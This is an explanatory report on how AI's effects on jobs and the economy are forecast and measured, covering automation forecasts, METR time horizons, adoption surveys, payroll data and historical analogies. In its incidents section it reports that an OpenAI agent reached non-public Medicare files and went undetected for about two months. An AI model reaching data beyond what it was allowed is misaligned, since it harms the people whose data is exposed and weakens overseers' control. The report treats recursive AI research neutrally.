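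Contrary to that warning, even a Bureau of Labor Statistics article checking such claims at one point describes the 47% as a forecast that total jobs would fall by 47% in 20 years. That would mean losing about a quarter of jobs each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, shrank that fast.

The article's main test covers 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had named as vulnerable, including truck drivers, cashiers and lawyers. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6% for all occupations.

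Several things can keep a job alive after a machine learns to do part of it:

- **Lower prices can bring in new customers.** Automated investment advice has existed since the early 2000s, yet the number of personal financial advisers grew by 30% between 2008 and 2018. Automation may have made advice affordable to people who could not have paid for it before.
- **Workers can change what they do.** Lawyers who spend less time reviewing documents can spend more on other tasks.
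- **A job title can cover very different work.** Some estimates counted three million drivers as replaceable by self-driving trucks. Only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers and other vehicles that seldom make long motorway journeys.

This evidence against Frey and Osborne is weaker than it appears. The 27 occupations are examples from several works, so they do not test the full list of 702. The data also end in 2018, about halfway through the period and four years before ChatGPT was released. Between 2019 and 2024, occupations with high computerisation scores had weaker employment than those with low scores. The scores may therefore have helped identify vulnerable occupations, even though the 47% figure could not show how many jobs would disappear.

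### How accurate are official job forecasts?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published forecasts for occupations for about 80 years. They are usually much less alarming than the famous warnings, but they have missed large changes too. In 1963 the bureau expected supersonic airliners to slow the growth in pilots' jobs, because faster planes could carry more traffic without a matching increase in crews.

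The economist Maxim Massenkoff used a language model to turn these largely verbal forecasts into numbers. Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025) reports that occupations expected to grow strongly grew significantly more than those expected to grow slowly or shrink. But a reader could have predicted growth nearly as well by assuming each occupation would continue to grow as it had over the previous decade.

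Figures from the bureau's article on automation show how both methods can fail.

| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 | Official forecast for 2008–2018 | Actual growth 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |
| Personal financial advisers | +87% | +30% | +30% |
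| All the occupations named as vulnerable | +9% | +8% | +8% |

The earlier trend was a much better guide than the official forecast to the losses among programmers, telemarketers and ticket agents, but it would have been far too high for interpreters and financial advisers. The official forecast for the whole group was almost exact because its overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Some of the differences may also come from the data, since the 1999–2009 figures are from a narrower survey and the government revised its list of occupations after 2010.

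Massenkoff's result suggests that jobs have usually disappeared over decades, so anyone predicting a sudden collapse should explain why this case will be different. But forecasts that extend past trends cannot predict a break from them, so they could be right about 95 of 100 occupations and still miss the five that suddenly collapse.

Extrapolating a trend can also produce false alarms. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams inferred a general law of accelerating progress from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

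### The cycle of technology panics

Fears about children and new media have recurred even more regularly. Radio ownership in the United States rose from 1.5 million sets in 1923 to 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking.

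Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this example to explain why research on such fears makes so little progress. In Greek myth, Sisyphus had to push a boulder up a hill for ever, because it rolled back down each time he reached the top. Orben describes four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A new technology takes up more of children's time, and adults connect it with whatever already worries them about the young.
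2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians respond to the concern, or exploit it, and ask scientists for a solution.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** Scientists treat the technology as unlike anything before it, so they start without a theory or methods to build on.
4. **No progress and a new panic.** Results arrive too slowly to guide policy, and attention moves to the next technology.

Researchers went through this with radio and television, and Orben sees the same happening with online games and social media. When a US task force concluded that violence on television contributed to violent behaviour, researchers had published a major study finding that television did not make children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged doctors not to play down television's effects just because the research lacked "straightforward, statistically validated" support.

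Orben mainly criticises how societies study new technologies. This criticism does not prove that the technologies were harmless, and fears that were wrong about several earlier technologies may still be right about the next one. Parents' fears about radio and social media sound alike, but social media can select content for a particular child and let strangers message her, which radio could not. The evidence on whether such differences matter remains disputed.

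A fear can also fade without anyone showing it was unfounded. Preston found that children who consumed more crime dramas were more nervous and slept worse, but she could not tell whether the dramas caused this or nervous children sought them out. People later stopped worrying about radio, which does not show it was harmless, since people also stop remarking on unusual weather that still affects their mood.

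*An AI Job Apocalypse* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues from past waves of automation that technological disruption "has no real bearing on total employment". Even where that is true, total employment can recover while the people who lost their jobs do not, as happened in towns that competed with Chinese imports. Past machines also replaced only some kinds of work, so their record cannot establish what would happen if a machine could replace most kinds.

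### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose experts have called 1,000 technologies potentially revolutionary, and 5% of them, or 50, go on to change work or daily life across society. Suppose they also sound a serious alarm about 80% of those 50 and 20% of the other 950.

| | Sweeping change follows | No sweeping change follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts sound the alarm** | 40 | 190 | 230 |
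| **Experts do not** | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, about 17%, are right. The experts are much better than chance at distinguishing sweeping changes from others, but most of their alarms are false because sweeping changes are rare. An alarm still raises the chance of a sweeping change from 5% to 17%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1.3%. Whether a 17% chance justifies action depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

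In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of sweeping changes that set off an alarm, and *f* the share of other technologies that do, then:

*Chance that an alarm is right = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)*

All three inputs in the example are guesses. Changing one at a time shows which matter most.

| Base rate (*b*) | Alarms when change is coming (*h*) | Alarms when it is not (*f*) | Chance that an alarm is right |
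|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Even if experts never missed a sweeping change, their alarms would be only slightly more reliable. Halving the false alarms would help much more. A second alarm from people who had judged the matter independently would raise the chance that the change is real from 17% to 46%, but experts usually read the same papers and talk to one another, so their judgments are usually not independent.

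The base rate is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on which technologies count as comparable. Comparing AI with steam and electricity gives a higher base rate than comparing it with every product that investors have called revolutionary. This is partly why Fisher and Severini see the dispute over whether AI will transform society as largely a disagreement about how to read the history of technology.

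Selection bias makes famous misses a poor basis for the estimate. A historian who wrote only about the 50 sweeping technologies would count 40 correct alarms and ten misses, but none of the 190 false alarms, and so would overestimate how reliable alarms are. A critic who collected only failed predictions would underestimate it.

The automation scare, the offshoring estimate and the 47% figure are also famous, so counting them gives no base rate either. To estimate one, researchers would need to list everything experts called revolutionary in, say, 1960, using only publications from the time, and then find out what became of each item.

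## How AI's progress and effects are tracked today, and what each measure can miss

Past alarms provide no reliable base rate, so observers have to judge AI by what they can measure now. A model must be able to do a task, businesses must then adopt it, and people must use it for that task before it can change jobs and national output. Measures of the earliest steps give the most warning but the least information about the economy.

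### Capability: how long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It runs an AI model six times on each task and estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

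If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls, the curve is:

*Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)*

With a time horizon of two hours and *k* = 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the model's working time. Models usually finish several times faster than people do.

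The horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, has recently doubled about every four months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Suppose only five tasks take people longer than 16 hours, and a model completes three of them. Its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If it also completes nearly every shorter task, it fails too rarely for anyone to locate its horizon. METR had built its tasks for weaker models, much as statisticians had built their price indexes for older products.

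METR's latest results, published on 20 November, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

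Most of the tasks behind METR's time-horizon curve have answers that a computer can check, and these are the tasks companies can most easily train models on. Treating the curve as a measure of AI in general risks repeating the mistake people made about American factories, when one fast-growing industry made the whole sector look healthy. METR itself warns against this, and expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. It also found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically.

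The units can mislead too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons using 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth required relatively little improvement in AI's abilities, so the same doubling time since then represents faster improvement.

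In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the curve greatly overstates what AI can do at work. He cites data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. This objection is serious because AI's economic effects depend on what it can do in real work. But staff may hand AI messier tasks as it improves, which would make its progress look slower than it is, and outsiders cannot check how the companies chose or scored the tasks.

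The delay is usually short. METR takes at least one or two weeks to test a model, but it skips some models. In August 2026, its page listed three recent models without a published time horizon, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Adoption: how many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, split into panels of about 200,000, and 10–15% of each panel (20,000–30,000 businesses) reply. The bureau publishes results every two weeks, less than a month after collecting them, which is very fast for official statistics.

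Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks whether the business uses AI in any function, including work such as marketing and accounting.

| Date | Question | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Producing goods or services | About 4% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | About 17% |
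| February 2026 | Any business function | 18% |

The share has since risen four points in eight months, to 22% on the same question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026).

If the two series are joined, adoption appears to rise by seven points in two months, more than in the previous two years. Goldschlag attributes the jump to the new wording. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7, the ratio of 17 to 10, roughly corrects for this and puts late 2023 at about 7%. On that basis, adoption grew by about five points a year before the change and about six points a year after it. The ratio may have been different in 2023, but the correction removes any sign of a sudden acceleration.

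A yes-or-no question also cannot show how much a business uses AI. A firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt a department around AI. A similar survey in 1910 would have counted a factory as electrified even if it had only replaced its steam engine with one large motor, a change that brought very little gain.

The bureau sometimes asks extra questions. In one set, more than 95% of firms reported that AI had not affected how many people they employed, and the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. Among firms using AI, 44% used it to help workers with their tasks and 10% to replace tasks. These answers may become less reliable over time. Goldschlag points out that a firm that has used AI for years and made other investments around it will struggle to say whether AI or those investments changed its workforce.

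Goldschlag also cites a study that found a productivity J-curve among American manufacturers that used AI. But the study relies on the Annual Business Survey, whose AI data are about two years old when published.

Surveys of individuals show much wider use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that by May 2026, 62% of Americans used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) at work or in their personal lives. Only about a quarter of them used it every day. In two surveys, use at work continued to rise towards 50%, but in a third it fell.

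Figures showing that half of workers and 22% of businesses use AI can both be right, because large firms employ many people and employees may use AI without their managers' knowledge. People may also use AI without realising it when it is built into other software. In a survey of executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, only 4% of firms, on balance, expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

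### Use: which parts of a job AI actually does

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and the forecasts about offshoring and automation went wrong when people took such a share for a prediction. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure it calls observed exposure, which tries to count only the tasks that people already give to AI. It combines three sources:

- **Tasks.** A US government database lists the tasks that make up about 800 occupations.
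- **What AI could do.** Ratings from 2023 give each task a score of 1 if a language model alone could at least double its speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.
- **What people use it for.** Anthropic's records show which tasks people use its Claude models for at work.

A task counts only if AI could in theory speed it up and Claude already does enough of it. Tasks that Claude does automatically get full weight, and those where people use Claude as an aid get half. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

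| Task in a hypothetical job | Share of working time | Theoretical score | How people use Claude | Added to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine queries | 40% | 1 | Automatically | 40 points |
| Writing reports | 30% | 1 | As an aid | 15 points |
| Updating records | 20% | 1 | Hardly at all | 0 |
| Visiting clients | 10% | 0 | Not at all | 0 |
| **Whole job** | **100%** | **90%** | | **55%** |

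In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none.

Anthropic interprets the gap in computing as room for AI to spread, but part of the gap comes from the weights, which count AI assistance about half as much as full automation. If people used Claude as an aid for every task it could speed up, observed exposure would still be only about half. A score of 33% could mean that AI fully automates a third of the work or helps with two-thirds of it, which would have very different effects on jobs.

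Other parts of the gap reflect real obstacles. Authorising drug refills has the highest theoretical score, but Anthropic has not seen Claude doing it. Laws, specialised software or the need for a person to check the result can all slow a technology's spread, as old buildings and steam engines slowed the adoption of electricity.

Like other company records, the measure covers only the company's own products, in this case Anthropic's. If accountants switch from a rival's model to Claude, observed exposure will rise even though they use AI no more than before. Outsiders also depend on Anthropic to update the figures. The theoretical ratings date from early 2023, when models could do much less.

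Still, the measure agrees to some extent with independent forecasts. Official projections of an occupation's growth to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure. The theoretical ratings alone show no such relationship. This correlation is weak support for the measure, because official forecasts have a mixed record.

### Employment: young workers and everyone else

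Anthropic used observed exposure to test whether AI was putting people out of work. It compared the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter of workers with that of workers with no exposure, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that provides the official unemployment rate. The gap between the two groups had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

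The test could detect an extra rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among exposed workers. It would easily detect what Anthropic calls a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which their unemployment doubled from 3% to 6%. But the most exposed quarter of American workers is about 40 million people, so roughly 400,000 could lose their jobs before the test detected a change.

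Even that is optimistic, because many people who lose their jobs stop looking for work, as they did in places that competed with Chinese imports. If AI displaced people in the same proportions as those imports did, employment in exposed jobs could fall by about 3.5 points before unemployment rose by one point.

Payroll records show a more worrying picture for young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from the payroll company ADP in their 2025 study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 6–16%, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the employment gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers was 19%.

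The monthly version of this study appears in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, which sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has declined noticeably in the two most exposed groups and grown in the other three. This pattern weakens with age and then disappears. It is also stronger in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while occupations where they use it as an aid show no clear pattern.

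A national average would hide a loss like this, as it hid the decline of factory towns. People aged 22 to 25 held only 7% of the jobs in the payroll sample at the start. If two-fifths of them worked in the most exposed occupations, a 19% loss of those young workers' jobs would reduce total employment by about 0.5%.

Most other studies based on the household survey find little effect. One found almost no difference in employment between workers more and less exposed to AI, and another found no significant change in the mix of occupations. A third study, however, linked exposure to lower employment and shorter hours. Goldschlag considers the survey of about 65,000 households too small to study groups such as young programmers.

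These findings may be consistent with the payroll data, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job and so records no occupation for a graduate who has never had a job. When Anthropic looked at hiring, it found that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations 14% less often than in 2022, while hiring of people over 25 had not fallen. The drop was barely statistically significant, and some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

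The payroll study also covers only employers that use ADP, and it has no record of what happens to people who never get a job with one of them. It is harder still to tell whether AI caused the changes the study found. Goldschlag cites one suggestion that they were caused by remote work, which is common in the same occupations as AI. Young people without degrees have also had trouble finding work, which AI in office jobs cannot easily explain.

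Other government records could help, but each is slow or incomplete. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, describes linked records that follow workers from one employer to the next. They arrive four to six months late and give a worker's industry but not their occupation. Weekly unemployment claims are available much sooner, but in some years most unemployed people did not apply for benefits. Beech concludes that federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market.

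### Output: signs of a takeoff

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* sets out 12 indicators, several of which come from a test that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021. The lab launched the indicators on 10 June 2026 as three dashboards, covering employment, adoption and "takeoff", which means explosive economic growth in which machines do most of the work that people do now (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

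For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate how the series might have moved if it had then stayed around its 2010 level. They count the latest value as mild evidence of takeoff if it is above 80% of the simulations, and as strong evidence if it is above 95%.

| Rating in June 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
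| Mild evidence | Computing equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The researchers saw "no decisive evidence" of takeoff. They had the same view in late July, by which time they had renamed it "transformation".

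Five of the 12 indicators pointed towards takeoff. Each has a 20% chance of doing so even if nothing unusual is happening, so two or three would be normal. If the indicators were independent, five or more would point that way by chance about 7% of the time. Several overlap, which makes a chance result like this more likely. Both strong ratings come from shares that had been rising for years before ChatGPT. The researchers deliberately count a continuing rise as evidence, though it could have nothing to do with AI.

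Using fixed rules for 12 indicators makes it harder to pick whichever figure supports a favourite theory, but the tracker will probably detect change late. Output and productivity come at the end of the causal chain, and both could follow a J-curve, staying low for years before they rise. Nordhaus's test included productivity growth that standard accounts leave out, which might have reduced the delay. The researchers dropped that indicator for now because nobody publishes regular estimates of it.

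### AI research done by AI

If AI can speed up the work of building better AI, capability could grow faster than past trends suggest. Anthropic tracks this with an index of how much of its own AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude models supplied the ratings, so the index could change because the models score more or less generously, even if Claude's role in the research stays the same. No outside body publishes a comparable series.

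One independent estimate comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

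The estimate relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Employees gave much higher figures. Those using the most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may have overestimated, as people often do when they judge a tool's effect on themselves. But even if they were right, the overall gain could be modest. Suppose that half of the time needed to build a better model goes on staff work and half on training runs that AI cannot shorten.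 If staff do their part 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that explaining the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a better reason for secrecy than fear of lawsuits, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

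The arrangement did expose one gap between what Anthropic published and what it believed. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less certain and thought the true figure could plausibly be above two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning.

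In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the acceleration in AI progress is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace.

### Incidents: when outsiders find out

Records of AI incidents have a different kind of delay, because someone must discover an incident and then disclose it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer on its own, reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September.

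The government therefore learned of the event about three months after it happened. The company itself did not know for roughly the first two months, so a stricter duty to report could have shortened only the last part of the delay.

This case shows how a count of incidents can mislead, although a single case cannot show how long such delays usually are. Anyone counting known incidents at the end of July would have missed this one, and might have taken the low count as a sign that agents were behaving well. A later rise in the count could come from better detection or greater openness as easily as from more incidents.

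### Where the measures agree

| Measure | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | At least one or two weeks; some models never measured | Messy work and work that needs judgement |
| Census Bureau business survey | Less than a month | How much each business uses AI |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | Irregular updates | Use of other companies' AI |
| ADP payroll data | Monthly updates | Causes, and people whom ADP's clients never hire |
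| Household survey | Monthly | Small groups, and graduates who have never had a job |
| Stanford's takeoff indicators | Monthly updates of slower official data | Effects that have not yet reached output |
| Anthropic's index of AI-led research | Irregular updates | Errors in its own models' ratings |
| Known incidents | About three months in the Medicare case | Incidents that nobody has discovered or disclosed |

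METR's tests and Anthropic's internal scores both show AI improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers. People and businesses use it for much less than it could do. No measure shows large job losses across the economy, and US productivity figures do not yet show a clear change in trend.

The clearest sign of harm is that employers seem to be hiring fewer people in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI. Payroll records and the household survey both suggest this, and their agreement is worth taking seriously because the data are collected separately. But both comparisons depend on estimates of which occupations are exposed. If remote work or something else has hit those occupations harder than others, its effect would be wrongly attributed to AI in both.

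## Where AI resembles the precedents and where it differs

People often reason about AI from precedents because today's measures cannot show where it is heading. They call it the new electricity, another China shock, or a technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Each comparison fits some properties of AI and not others, but people seldom say which properties they mean.

### Comparing one property at a time

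In *AI is (not) the new*, Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) propose a way to make such comparisons more exact. They ask where a technology acts, by what principle it organises its material there, and what technical mechanism it uses. They separate structural effects, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on what people do with the technology. The printing press necessarily produced thousands of identical copies, which ended the errors scribes made when copying by hand. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also required translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers.

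One of their examples compares a language model with an index. Both help people find information, but an index points to a document, while a language model composes an answer from patterns across a huge number of texts. A citation added afterwards does not show where the answer came from, so a company could obey a rule requiring citations without making its answers traceable. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a better library catalogue may overlook this and expect added citations to fix the lack of sources. As one remedy, the researchers suggest restricting some models to searching and summarising fixed databases that people can audit.

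They may overstate the problem, since a reader can at least open the cited page and check whether it supports the answer. They also accept that people can dispute which effects are structural.

The comparison with nuclear weapons can mislead in a similar way. In *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It’s Building It Anyway*, Thompson (2026) asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, why the United States should let private firms build AI for profit if it is like nuclear weapons, which they are not allowed to build. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at the same time.

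AI may resemble nuclear weapons in the worst harm it could do, but it spreads differently. Makrehchi (2025) points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex plants, whereas AI models spread cheaply once their weights (the numbers that make up a model) are public. Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling the materials, but they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

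### Does AI have to spread as slowly as electricity?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, so a technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be important. A post called *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions the word because their view seems to allow for AI that could replace people in much of their work within a few decades.

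Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes a long causal chain with four stages. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and better AI does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly. They told readers disappointed by GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, that a weak release was no reason to accept their view.

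Only some of the factors that slowed electrification apply to AI. Factories electrified slowly largely because their old plants still made money. A firm can adopt AI without abandoning a building, because its staff already have computers and it can pay by the month. The forty-year delay is therefore a poor forecast for AI, though firms still have to reorganise work and train people. Krugman also warns against relying too much on electrification as a precedent. He would give equal weight to the post-war productivity boom, which was not driven by any radical new technology, and to the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early.

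Critics are right that AI is gaining users faster than earlier technologies did. Most Americans were using generative AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, whereas few homes had electric light seventeen years after the first power station opened. But trying a chatbot takes far less effort than wiring a house.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", because access to a tool does not mean people rely on it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users in two months, but apparently took about a year to add the next 100 million.

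Hours of use matter more for productivity than the share of people using AI. When about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, Narayanan put use at roughly one hour per working week, according to *AI normal technology* (2025). Suppose a person with AI can do 80 minutes of work in an hour. Someone who uses it for one hour of a 40-hour week then produces about 0.8% more. To produce 10% more, they would need to use it for 12 hours a week.

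The critics also reply that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, or teach employees how to use it, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. This could remove delays caused by a shortage of skilled people, but it would not settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes or change a law that requires a doctor's signature.

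AI may also speed up its own development. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others, AI agents take over AI research and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that this research happens in relative isolation inside a laboratory. But Narayanan and Kapoor think each advance depends partly on experience from real use, so slow adoption would also hold back research.

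The two sides therefore expect very different things in the next few years:

- **Gradual change.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on the economist Charles Jones, who calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.
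- **Rapid change.** *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving in the year of its title. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to the Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* (2025).

Outside the AI companies, 2026 has mostly gone as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Fewer than a quarter of American businesses report using AI, and productivity shows no clear change of trend. Their expectations about progress inside the companies have proved less accurate. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, makes "nowhere close" hard to defend, though it does not show that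 such a loop can run without people. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

Faster research may not lead to faster adoption. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argues that commentators confuse a technology that can improve itself with an economy that adopts it at an accelerating pace. However, a year of little change outside AI laboratories is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because in that scenario the decisive progress happens inside a laboratory.

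### Is AI another China shock?

Makrehchi suggests AI will resemble earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and laws adapt to it within years, and differ from them if it overwhelms these institutions within months. But slow change can also do lasting damage. The China shock took well over a decade to unfold, yet some places and many workers never fully adjusted.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks that AI "is following the same playbook" as globalization, but with office work affected instead of factory work. He means this as good news, according to *‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg, 2026). American unemployment stayed low overall after China joined the WTO, and cheaper Chinese parts helped American businesses grow. Slok expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

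The Stimson Center, a research organisation, uses the same comparison as a warning and wants the United States to prepare for another wave of job losses. Slok compares national totals, while the Stimson Center compares what happened to displaced workers. Even the national totals need careful reading. Rogelberg mentions a 50% rise in real manufacturing output since 2001 as a benefit of Chinese parts, but similar figures misled people before, when better computers accounted for most of the growth.

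The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American policy organisation, thinks the comparison is too pessimistic. EIG's *AI versus the China Shock* compares the 5% of workers most exposed to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 with workers who could use AI to do at least half of their tasks in half the time or less. The table combines figures from that analysis with one from The New Bazaar's *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), a podcast interview with EIG's chief economist, Adam Ozimek. Ozimek had earlier tested Blinder's offshoring scores.

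| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Most exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| High-school education or less | About 60% | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Among the best-paid third of workers | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure in the ten hardest-hit commuting zones, relative to the average zone | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

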